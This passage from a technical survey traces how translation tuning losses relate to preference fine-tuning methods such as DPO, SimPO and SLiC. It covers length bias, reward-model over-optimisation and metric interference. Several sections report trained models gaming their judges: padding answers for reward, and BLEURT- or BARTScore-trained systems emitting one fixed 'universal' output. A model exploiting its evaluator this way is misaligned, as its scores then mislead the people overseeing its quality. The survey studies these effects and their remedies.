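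The word reward adds a constant γ to a translation's score for each word. After ordinary training, Murray and Chiang learned γ from about 1,000 sentences, raising it when the outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they were longer. Log-linear systems had long used a word-count feature for the same purpose, and *Neural Machine Translation* notes that MERT can also set the reward for a neural system. The learned value ranged from 0.35 to 1.2 depending on the language pair and beam size, so it needs retuning for each system. Length normalisation needs no tuning, and it gave slightly higher BLEU scores than the word reward on German–English.

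Neither correction helps in the running example. With a word reward, the scores are −10 + 10γ for A, −6 + 5γ for B and −16 + 20γ for C. B ranks first when γ is below 2/3 and C ranks first when it is above, so A never ranks first. A length correction can make a system prefer longer outputs, but it doesn't measure their quality.

Sequence-level training does have that information, and it can correct output length as a side effect. Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained seven versions of a Japanese–English system, first with likelihood and then with MRT. The table gives averages over the seven versions. RIBES is a metric that focuses on word order.

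| Training | Word reward | Length ratio | BLEU | RIBES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | None | 90.4% | 23.5 | 74.7 |
| Likelihood | 0.8 | 99.6% | 25.2 | 74.5 |
| MRT | None | 98.1% | 26.1 | 75.7 |

The length ratios ranged from 88.5% to 92.1% under likelihood training and from 97.3% to 99.2% under MRT. BLEU's brevity penalty gives short candidates an above-average loss, so MRT makes them less likely. But adding a single constant at search time achieved almost two thirds of MRT's gain in BLEU, so some of the improvement that papers credit to sequence-level losses may come from better output length. RIBES rose only with MRT, so MRT also improved something other than length.

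In the SLiC paper, Zhao and colleagues make a similar claim for summaries. They found that length normalisation during beam search had little effect on the calibrated model, although the fine-tuned model had needed it before calibration. SLiC thus relied on the ranking loss to control length, whereas Edunov and colleagues normalised for length inside the loss.

### When the judge prefers the wrong length

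Training on a judge corrects output length only if the judge rewards the right length, and PRO's judge did not. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, tuned Arabic–English systems on one set from a NIST evaluation and two sets of recorded talks. The table gives the length ratios on the tuning sets, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Judge | NIST | Talks, set 1 | Talks, set 2 |
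| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRO | BLEU+1 per sentence | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO | BLEU+1 with a smoothed brevity penalty | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| PRO | Corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA | BLEU+1 per sentence | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA | Corpus-level BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT | Corpus-level BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

Part of the shortfall came from the smoothing in BLEU+1. Suppose an output shares no four-word sequence with the human translation. A five-word output contains two such sequences, so adding one to both the matches and the total gives a share of 1/3. A ten-word output contains seven, which gives 1/8. Smoothing therefore gives more credit to the shorter output but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. Nakov and colleagues offset this by also adding one word to the length of the human translation. For a nine-word output and a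 ten-word human translation, this raises the penalty from about 10% to about 20%.

The other part came from scoring each sentence alone, where a long translation can't make up for a short one. Each translation therefore stays slightly short, and the small differences add up. The corpus-level versions of PRO and MIRA in the table score each sentence together with counts from earlier outputs, which removed the bias completely for PRO.

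PRO successfully optimised sentence-level BLEU. Its average score was higher than MERT's on all three tuning sets, although MERT's translations had better lengths. Changing how PRO selected its pairs barely affected the length ratio, so pair selection was not the main cause of the short translations. However, MIRA's translations were less short than PRO's when both used the same sentence-level metric, which suggests that a small part of the bias came from PRO itself.

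Fixing the length raised BLEU by up to 0.65 points on one of the talks sets and 0.37 on the NIST set. On the other talks set, the fixes raised BLEU only slightly or lowered it. The test sentences there needed slightly shorter translations than the tuning sentences did, which no tuning method can predict.

Other metrics also bias output length. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, note that tuning on METEOR produces translations that are too long, and that even MERT can make them pathologically verbose. METEOR gives most weight to recall, the share of the human translation's words that appear in the output, and extra words can never lower recall. Tuning on TER, the edit-based error rate, produces translations that are too short.

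Even with a sound metric, output length depends on the tuning data. Guzmán and colleagues tuned systems on twelve sets and measured verbosity, the number of translated words per input word, in both the human translations and the systems' output. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for MERT and 0.44 for a corrected version of PRO. Systems tuned with MERT produced a nearly fixed number of words per input word. With PRO, verbosity also depended on the length of the input sentences, because adding one to a count matters more when the count is small.

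Developers could control output length simply by selecting tuning sentences by length. When Guzmán and colleagues tuned PRO on only the longest half of an Arabic–English set, with one human translation per sentence, the ratio of output length to reference length on test data rose from 0.934 to 0.969, and BLEU rose from 28.9 to 29.5.

### Monsters in the training pairs

Tuning on long sentences was safe only because that version of PRO contained a correction. Without it, the result could be disastrous, as Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, had discovered. They had hoped that longer sentences would reduce the smoothing problem. Instead PRO scored 44.70 BLEU on the test set, against 47.53 for MERT. The reason was in the pairs:

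| Round | Words in the better output | Words in the worse output | BLEU+1 of the worse output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the better outputs happened to be slightly longer than the worse ones. PRO learned to favor longer translations and overshot, so the next candidate lists contained much longer ones. PRO trains on the pairs with the largest difference in quality, and nearly all of these now matched a reasonable translation with a very long, very bad one, which Nakov and colleagues call a monster. Such pairs give almost no information about which of two reasonable translations is better. Each round also keeps the candidates from earlier rounds, so the monsters stay in the lists.

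PRO's metric did not cause the problem. MIRA scored 47.59 with PRO's own sentence-level BLEU+1, while PRO scored only 21.35 with a version of MIRA's metric. The smoothing fix from the year before raised PRO's score only to 45.71 and did not remove the monsters. Nakov and colleagues therefore treat this as a separate problem from PRO's usual tendency to produce short output.

Two changes to the pairs solved it:

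| PRO's pairs | BLEU, tuned on long sentences | Standard deviation | BLEU, tuned on all sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest differences in quality | 44.70 | 0.27 | 47.80 |
| Same, with lengths at most 5 words apart | 48.09 | 0.02 | 47.73 |
| Random choice | 47.87 | 0.15 | 47.59 |

The length cap also made the results much more stable across the three runs. Choosing pairs at random worked because it no longer favored the monsters, but it gave slightly worse results on the full tuning set, which had none. Without monsters, tuning benefits from pairs with clear differences in quality.

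### Why preference training makes answers longer

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and used each to train a seven-billion-parameter model with PPO. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close the output came to a target length, which they set above the starting model's average. The win rates measure how often language models simulating human raters preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's.

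| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
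| Win rate, PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group, to find the share of the increase not due to length. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within groups. The share on Stack is higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

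The reward models exaggerated a mild length bias in the data. They learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions mostly followed length, even when this made them wrong. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn when the real reasons for a preference are hard to learn.

The success of the length reward is strong evidence that these reward models added little, but weaker evidence that raters want only length. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length reward wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the one trained with the reward model. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The simulated raters were therefore not simply rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the starting model matters, because it discourages padding and repetition, so the model has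 to write more descriptive answers to gain length. When they removed the penalty, the win rate of the model trained with the length reward fell to 53%.

DPO makes answers longer too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summaries. Preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. On both tasks, the trained models' answers were about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected answers in the data.

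Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, β times the log of an output's new probability divided by its original one. On the training pairs, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers from the trained model, length explained 30–46% of its variance. They conclude that the model extrapolates a small bias to lengths absent from the training data. But part of this correlation would arise whatever the model had learned. Averaged over a model's own samples, the log ratio is a sum of divergences, one per token, and none of them can be negative, so longer samples would tend to have a higher implicit reward.

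A small length bias in the preference pairs can also affect training through the score. The gradient of a total log probability has one term per token, so a longer output contributes more terms. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's gradient therefore encourages verbosity when the preferred answers are systematically longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the optimisation is itself sensitive to length. Its remedy changes how tokens count towards the likelihood, which made outputs 10–40% shorter and improved performance.

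### A score that favours short outputs can train long ones

The running example shows how total log probabilities can make translations too short and chat answers too long. A plain logistic loss on the totals, as in the earlier comparison with DPO, pushes almost entirely toward raising A over B, where the better output is longer. With per-token scores, the pushes are nearly equal, at 0.45 for A over B and 0.55 for A over C.

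Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tested this directly by removing length normalisation and the margin from the loss, one at a time. They trained two versions of Mistral 7B, one fine-tuned only on example conversations and one already trained as an assistant. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Base version | Assistant version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
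| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Without normalisation, the models produced long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. The rank correlation between output length and log probability per token was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's correlation falls in between because its reference scores partly offset the effect of length.

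This correlation is a poor guide to what a model writes, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Their Llama 3 8B model's answers averaged 1,825 characters after SimPO and 1,837 after DPO, both slightly below the starting model's 1,899. Shorter answers therefore don't explain SimPO's advantage over DPO in these tests. Contrastive preference optimization, which uses total log probabilities without a reference model, produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's, even though its loss includes a likelihood anchor.

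### The old remedies, often with the sign reversed

Most remedies for long answers have a counterpart in translation.

| Remedy | Translation | Preference fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide the score by length | Beam search, losses of Edunov and colleagues | SimPO |
| Add a fixed amount per token | Bonus during search | Penalty in the reward or in DPO's loss |
| Restrict pairs by length | Cap on the difference in length | Equal numbers of longer and shorter winners |
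| Choose pairs at random | Random choice in PRO | Random answers from other prompts |

The penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO is the closest relative of the word reward. They subtracted α times the number of tokens from the reward in DPO's original objective and repeated the derivation. If n₊ and n₋ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected output, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(βG + α(n₊ − n₋))

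The length term accounts for part of the raters' choice, so training doesn't have to fit that part by changing the model. With α = 0.05, the initial push toward A over B drops from 0.50 to 0.44 because A is longer than B, and the push toward A over C rises to 0.62 because A is shorter than C.

Murray and Chiang's reward applies only when the system translates, while Park and colleagues' length term applies only in training. In the ideal solution, that term acts as a penalty of α/β per token. With α = 0.01, which they used for dialogue, and β = 0.1, an answer with 50 extra tokens is about 150 times less likely than it would be under plain DPO. In translation, the same kind of constant was a bonus. Singhal and colleagues cite Murray and Chiang's reward as similar to their own length penalty, but for the opposite problem.

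With the length penalty, Park and colleagues could weaken the divergence penalty without getting longer answers. When answers had the same average length as those from plain DPO with β = 0.5, the win rate judged by GPT-4 was close to 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries. Other tests were less favourable. Meng and colleagues tried the length-penalised loss on four models, and the length-adjusted win rate changed by +2.3, +0.5, −0.6 and +0.8 points compared with DPO. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added the penalty to a version of DPO that generates new answers in several rounds, and found that it shortened answers only to a limited extent and that a length penalty on the reward did no better.

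Penalising length inside PPO was even harder. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length term from the reward, the reward did not improve during training on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from standard PPO.

Their changes to the pairs worked better, though not on every dataset. They removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens. These were shorter than the starting model's answers and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. PRO's length cap was simpler and more reliable, perhaps because monsters are easy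 to recognise, whereas the length bias in preference data is spread over many ordinary pairs.

The other change was to add pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question ranks above a preferred answer to a different question. Length doesn't help identify the better answer in these pairs, and if anything it favors the worse one. The correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. As with random choice in PRO, the benefit came from diluting the pairs that had skewed training.

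Length normalisation is also used for tasks other than chat. *TAB-PO* (2026) applies it to models that extract structured records from text, where one output may hold a single record and another many. Without it, long outputs would dominate the gradient simply because they contain more tokens.

### Chat answers have no correct length

Translation researchers can compare an output's length with that of a human translation, so they know that a length ratio of 0.95 is too low and that a fix that raises it to 1.04 has gone too far. Chat answers have no comparable target, and raters often prefer longer ones, sometimes with good reason. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work which found that automatic judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. Shortening such answers may make them worse.

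Without a target, it is also hard to tell when a correction has gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. An older model scored verbose answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, penalised verbosity instead and could score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

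Penalizing length can also have side effects that are easy to miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with three billion weights using GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference learning and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

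The usual substitute for a target is the length-controlled win rate, which fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and removes the effect of length. This makes padding an ineffective way to raise a model's leaderboard rank. But the correction is the same whether an extra paragraph is useful or empty, whereas a translation metric can compare the additional words with a human translation.

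## Does training harder against the judge make outputs worse?

All the losses described so far bring a model's scores closer to a judge's ratings. If the judge overrates some kind of output, such as overly long text, training makes it more common. *M^2PO* (2025) describes another example in translation, where metrics that work without a human translation often miss partial omissions. A fluent translation with a phrase missing can therefore score well, and training on such a metric may reward leaving things out.

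### Metrics that agree with people can be poor targets

Och found that training on a metric mostly improves the score on that metric. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested whether training on the metrics that agree best with people produces the best translations. They tuned systems on different metrics with MERT, and online workers then compared the systems' translations of 200 sentences per language pair.

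One of the metrics was TERp, an edit distance that also matches synonyms and paraphrases. Earlier studies had found that it agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did. Another was a version of METEOR tuned to match human rankings.

| Workers preferred | Chinese–English | Arabic–English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-tuned to TERp-tuned | 57.5% (p = 0.02) | 49.0% (p = 0.42) |
| NIST-tuned to TERp-tuned | 55.0% (p = 0.09) | 56.0% (p = 0.05) |
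| BLEU-tuned to METEOR-tuned | 54.5% (p = 0.11) | 62.0% (p < 0.001) |

Tuning to TERp clearly worked no better than tuning to BLEU, even though TERp agrees better with human judgments. The evidence that it worked worse is weaker, because only one of the four comparisons with TERp is clearly significant. Each comparison also used only one tuned system per metric. When Cer and colleagues repeated the Chinese–English tuning five times with TERp, the BLEU scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so an unlucky run could explain part of the difference.

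Systems tuned on word error rate were about as good as those tuned on TERp. Cer and colleagues conclude that their systems lacked the features to take advantage of the more sophisticated metric. A neural network is much more flexible, but that flexibility also lets it find outputs that a weighted sum of 15 or so features could never produce.

### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used MRT to look for such outputs. They trained translation models in six language directions with likelihood, then continued training with one of six metrics as the judge. The metrics included BLEURT and COMET, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Two others were BERTScore, which compares words by their internal representations in a language model, and BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model gives it.

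The table shows how the scores of English–German models had changed by the time the training metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

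The model trained on BLEURT often failed to translate. It wrote the same German text about a hotel with an excellent location and helpful staff for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the human translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. They also occurred with BARTScore, where a German–English model trained on the metric often just repeated "Mallorca!".

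The translation data contained many hotel reviews, which made sentences like those easy for the model to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT overrates them because its training data came partly from the same source. The collapse seems to require both conditions, since MRT can promote a bad output only if the model generates it as a candidate. Training on BLEURT caused no such collapse when the models translated into English.

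The amount of training also mattered. In the English–German run trained against BLEURT, the BLEURT score peaked after 5,750 steps, while COMET peaked after 550 steps in the run trained against COMET. Early in the BLEURT run, COMET improved too, but BLEU and BERTScore had already fallen. Harder training made the outputs worse here, and the BLEURT score alone would not have shown it.

Adding likelihood training on the human translation, much like the anchor term of Edunov and colleagues, prevented the collapse. So did combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. With BLEURT alone, the test outputs had about as much variety as if the model had been choosing among 96 sentences, but with either combination nearly every source sentence had its own translation again. However, Yan and colleagues had no human raters, so they could detect flaws only where the metrics disagreed.

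### Using the same metric for training and evaluation

Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when training SLiC. They chose a similarity measure partly to avoid directly optimising ROUGE, which they used for evaluation. Training on either measure raised ROUGE scores by nearly the same amount. But both measures compare a summary with the same human-written reference, so they may share some errors.

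*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *metric interference* for using the same metric, or related ones, both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. The paper studies this mainly in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several translations and uses a metric to pick the one closest on average to the others. This method involves no training, but it can exploit a metric's errors much as training can. The table gives English–Chinese results with 20 candidates per sentence. MetricX is another learned metric, for which lower scores are better.

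| Metric used to select | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 44.3 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 |

Outputs selected with COMET or BLEURT scored more than a point higher on the metric used to select them, but slightly lower on the other and more than four points lower on BLEU. MetricX scores improved in both cases, so some of the gain may be real. These results are for English–Chinese, the most extreme language pair. In the other pairs, the learned metrics agreed with each other.

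Interference was weaker when a metric only selected training data. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics to choose 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small model on each selection. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored all three models above one trained on random examples. Pombal and colleagues did not test preference training, though they cite earlier work that found similar problems with contrastive preference optimization.

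The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one being optimized. Pombal and colleagues tested this with human ratings from WMT24, an annual translation competition, where one system had used COMET to select its outputs. They measured how well each metric reproduced the human comparisons between this system and its competitors. COMET scored 0.828 out of 1, and two other learned metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, scored 0.822 and 0.820. Switching to another learned metric therefore didn't help, probably because these metrics have similar designs and training data. A metric that only counts matching character sequences is less closely related to COMET, but it scored just 0.596, so independence alone is not enough.

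Pombal and colleagues' remedy is to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. They fit the predictor on outputs that no metric had selected. The predictor scored 0.828, the same as COMET, and did slightly better than COMET when comparing only the strongest systems (0.685 against 0.678).

The problem is common in practice. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (Cheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the 19 WMT24 systems, including the best overall, used COMET models or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose their outputs. The system in Pombal and colleagues' test came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not according to human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which presents the next year's automatic results,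 warns that its ranking may favour systems that choose outputs this way and that human evaluation will replace it.

### How quality rises and then falls

In preference fine-tuning, this problem is usually called *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a reward model with six billion weights in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained and tested smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

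Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, its gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

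Random errors in the reward model cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose the reward is quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose reward is 2 above average then has an expected quality 1 above average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but selecting for higher reward still raises expected quality. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing larger for unusual outputs, as with BLEURT's hotel reviews.

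Larger reward models and more training pairs gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. One limitation is that the gold model has the same architecture as the reward models trained on its labels, so people might have disagreed with all of them.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

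With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the starting model. When β was low, which allows large changes, most runs of the largest model performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Repeated training on the same pairs therefore can't be the only cause of the decline. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to decline than the other two losses and showed little or no decline with 6.9 billion weights, which supports Azar and colleagues' argument for a finite target.

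Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, but a simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the similar curves are weak evidence of a shared cause. Rafailov and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that outputs missing from the training data can gain probability without affecting the loss. This resembles likelihood displacement more than exploitation of a faulty rating.

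During training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly was a useful guide to its win rate. Adding Park and colleagues' length penalty did not remove the decline, so longer summaries could not fully explain it.

### SimPO's objective in online training

SimPO has no reference model to limit how far training can change the model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that SimPO's basic loss, without length normalisation or the margin, follows from DPO's derivation if one replaces the divergence penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many outputs. The paper then tests the objective with this bonus in online reinforcement learning with a reward model, but does not test SimPO itself.

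They trained the same three sizes of model on the same summarisation task. At the learning rate that worked well with a divergence penalty, every model trained with the entropy bonus over-optimised. At a rate ten times lower, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did equally well without the bonus. The middle model, with 2.8 billion weights, over-optimised even at a rate 20 times lower and never beat its starting point.

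When a model drifts from the reference, the divergence penalty grows and pulls it back, but the entropy bonus can reward further drift because it is larger for less probable outputs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the fixed training pairs and the margin limit how much it changes the model. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model was the least stable.

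### Comparing the remedies

Using several metrics is an old remedy. In *Learning to Translate with Multiple Objectives*, Duh, Sudoh and colleagues (2012) adapted PRO to prefer a candidate unless another scores better on one metric and at least as well on the others. Suppose a second judge gives A, B and C costs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. A beats B on both judges, but neither A nor C beats the other on both, so the adapted PRO would learn to rank A and C above B. Their method generally gave better combinations of scores than tuning on a weighted average of the metrics. In one experiment, tuning on BLEU and RIBES together gave a higher RIBES score (0.685) than tuning on RIBES alone (0.68). Duh and colleagues did not ask people to compare the translations.

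*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) reports stronger evidence for combining metrics. Translations selected with a combination often scored better even on metrics outside it. Together with Yan and colleagues' results, this suggests that combining metrics can offset their errors, as long as the metrics don't share them.

A divergence penalty limits how far a model can exploit those errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had about the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. This fits Çağatan and Akgün's results, because a penalty can keep a model from reaching the decline without raising the peak. The penalty may be unnecessary if the judge is reliable, as in Shivakumar and colleagues' work on speech recognition, where the judge had a correct transcript.

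Early stopping requires knowing when output quality peaks, and the judge used for training can't show this if its score keeps rising. A held-out judge is therefore useful even when it doesn't influence training. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) applies a careful version of this to reranking, using one metric only to select translations and five others to evaluate them. People also rated the English–Japanese output. For the other six language pairs, the evaluation relied on the five metrics, some of which may share the selection metric's errors.

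## Were the old losses borrowed or reinvented?

Several preference losses have nearly the same formulas as older translation losses, but this alone doesn't show that anyone copied them. The formulas are short, and people with different starting points could easily arrive at the same one. The best evidence of borrowing is a citation at the point where a paper introduces its loss. Shared authors or code make borrowing more plausible without proving it. A different derivation, or an older source that both fields knew, suggests that the two fields arrived at the loss independently. A missing citation is weaker evidence of independence, since authors often don't cite ideas they regard as common knowledge.

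### What the papers cite

Seven earlier works cover most of the old losses: MERT (Och), minimum risk (Smith and Eisner; Shen et al.), PRO (Hopkins and May), margin losses (Taskar et al.; Tsochantaridis et al.), and neural versions of several of these (Edunov et al.).

This section introduces three of the later papers. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained summarisation models to rank their own candidates. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted SLiC to human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used DPO to train translation models. The table also includes the original SLiC and DPO papers.

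| Method | Which of the seven the paper cites | Where the authors say the loss comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRIO | Och, Shen, Edunov, Hopkins and May, Taskar | Hopkins and May, and a 2020 summarisation paper |
| SLiC | Edunov | Edunov for expected reward, BRIO for the list-wise loss, no source for the rank and margin losses |
| SLiC-HF | None | SLiC |
| DPO | None | Reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, and Bradley–Terry |
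| DPO with minimum Bayes risk pairs | None | DPO |

BRIO is the clearest case of borrowing. Liu and colleagues cite Hopkins and May in the sentence that introduces their ranking loss. They credit Edunov and colleagues for adding likelihood training, and they cite Och where they describe generating new candidates with the trained model and training it again. Graham Neubig, a co-author, had co-written the 2016 survey of optimisation for statistical translation, so the team knew the older literature well.

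BRIO did change the loss. PRO fits a classifier to a sample of pairs, while BRIO applies a hinge loss to every pair among 16 candidates, with a margin that grows with the difference in rank. BRIO also explains why it prefers ranking to the margin losses of Edunov and colleagues, which can reach zero once the best candidate is far enough ahead, whatever the order of the rest. In the running example, C could stay above B. Hopkins and May had given much the same reason for ranking the whole list.

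Without the borrowed likelihood term, a model trained on the ranking loss could no longer write summaries and was useful only for choosing among those written by another model. Training with both terms raised the ROUGE score for single words on a set of news articles from 44.3 to 47.8. SLiC, however, kept most of its gain without any such anchor, so the need for one depends on the set-up.

SLiC's sources are harder to identify. Zhao and colleagues recommend the rank loss but name no source for it. With only two candidates, whose ranks differ by one, BRIO's list-wise loss without length normalisation is identical to the rank loss. The SLiC paper cites BRIO for the list-wise version a few lines after the rank loss, so the rank loss was probably a simplification of BRIO's. In the acknowledgements, Zhao and colleagues also thank David Grangier, one of Edunov's co-authors, for early discussions.

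SLiC-HF then took the rank loss and the likelihood anchor from SLiC. There is therefore a documented path from PRO through BRIO and SLiC to preference fine-tuning, although a reader couldn't reconstruct it from the SLiC-HF paper alone. That paper discusses only one piece of translation work, an earlier attempt to train on BLEU with reinforcement learning, which improved BLEU but not people's opinion of the output.

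DPO has no such link to translation tuning. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution of the penalised reward problem from work on reinforcement learning, including a 2007 paper on robot control. According to a note on author contributions, one author had proposed using language models as reward models, and another had started a discussion about replacing PPO with weighted regression.

Christopher Manning, one of DPO's three supervising authors, had co-written the 2010 study that used MERT to tune translation systems on different metrics. The DPO paper also cites Ranzato and colleagues on sequence-level training. So the team had some knowledge of the older work, but DPO's derivation doesn't use it. In BRIO's case, shared authors are good evidence of borrowing only because the citations also support that conclusion.

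The losses don't seem to have spread through shared code. Edunov and colleagues published an implementation of their losses in fairseq, a toolkit for text generation. BRIO builds on a different library, SLiC-HF uses Google's T5X framework, and one of DPO's authors wrote its first implementation.

### Common ancestors

PRO and DPO both use standard methods for learning from comparisons, which are older than either field's losses. This explains their similarity more simply than copying does.

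In a 1999 paper, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer turned ranking into classification by training a classifier on feature differences, as PRO later did. They used a support vector machine, which requires a margin, whereas PRO used a logistic classifier. Hopkins and May cite the 1999 paper, as do Edunov and colleagues for their multi-margin loss and Liu and colleagues in their discussion of margin losses.

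If the rewards are linear in the features, the usual loss for the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, −log σ(r₊ − r₋), is exactly that of a logistic classifier on feature differences. Someone who starts with classification will therefore arrive at the same formula as someone who starts with a model of human choice. The equivalence between PRO and DPO on a log-linear model can be explained without any contact between the two groups.

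The same thing happens with longer lists. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating them as a series of choices, first the best item, then the best of those left. For the running example,

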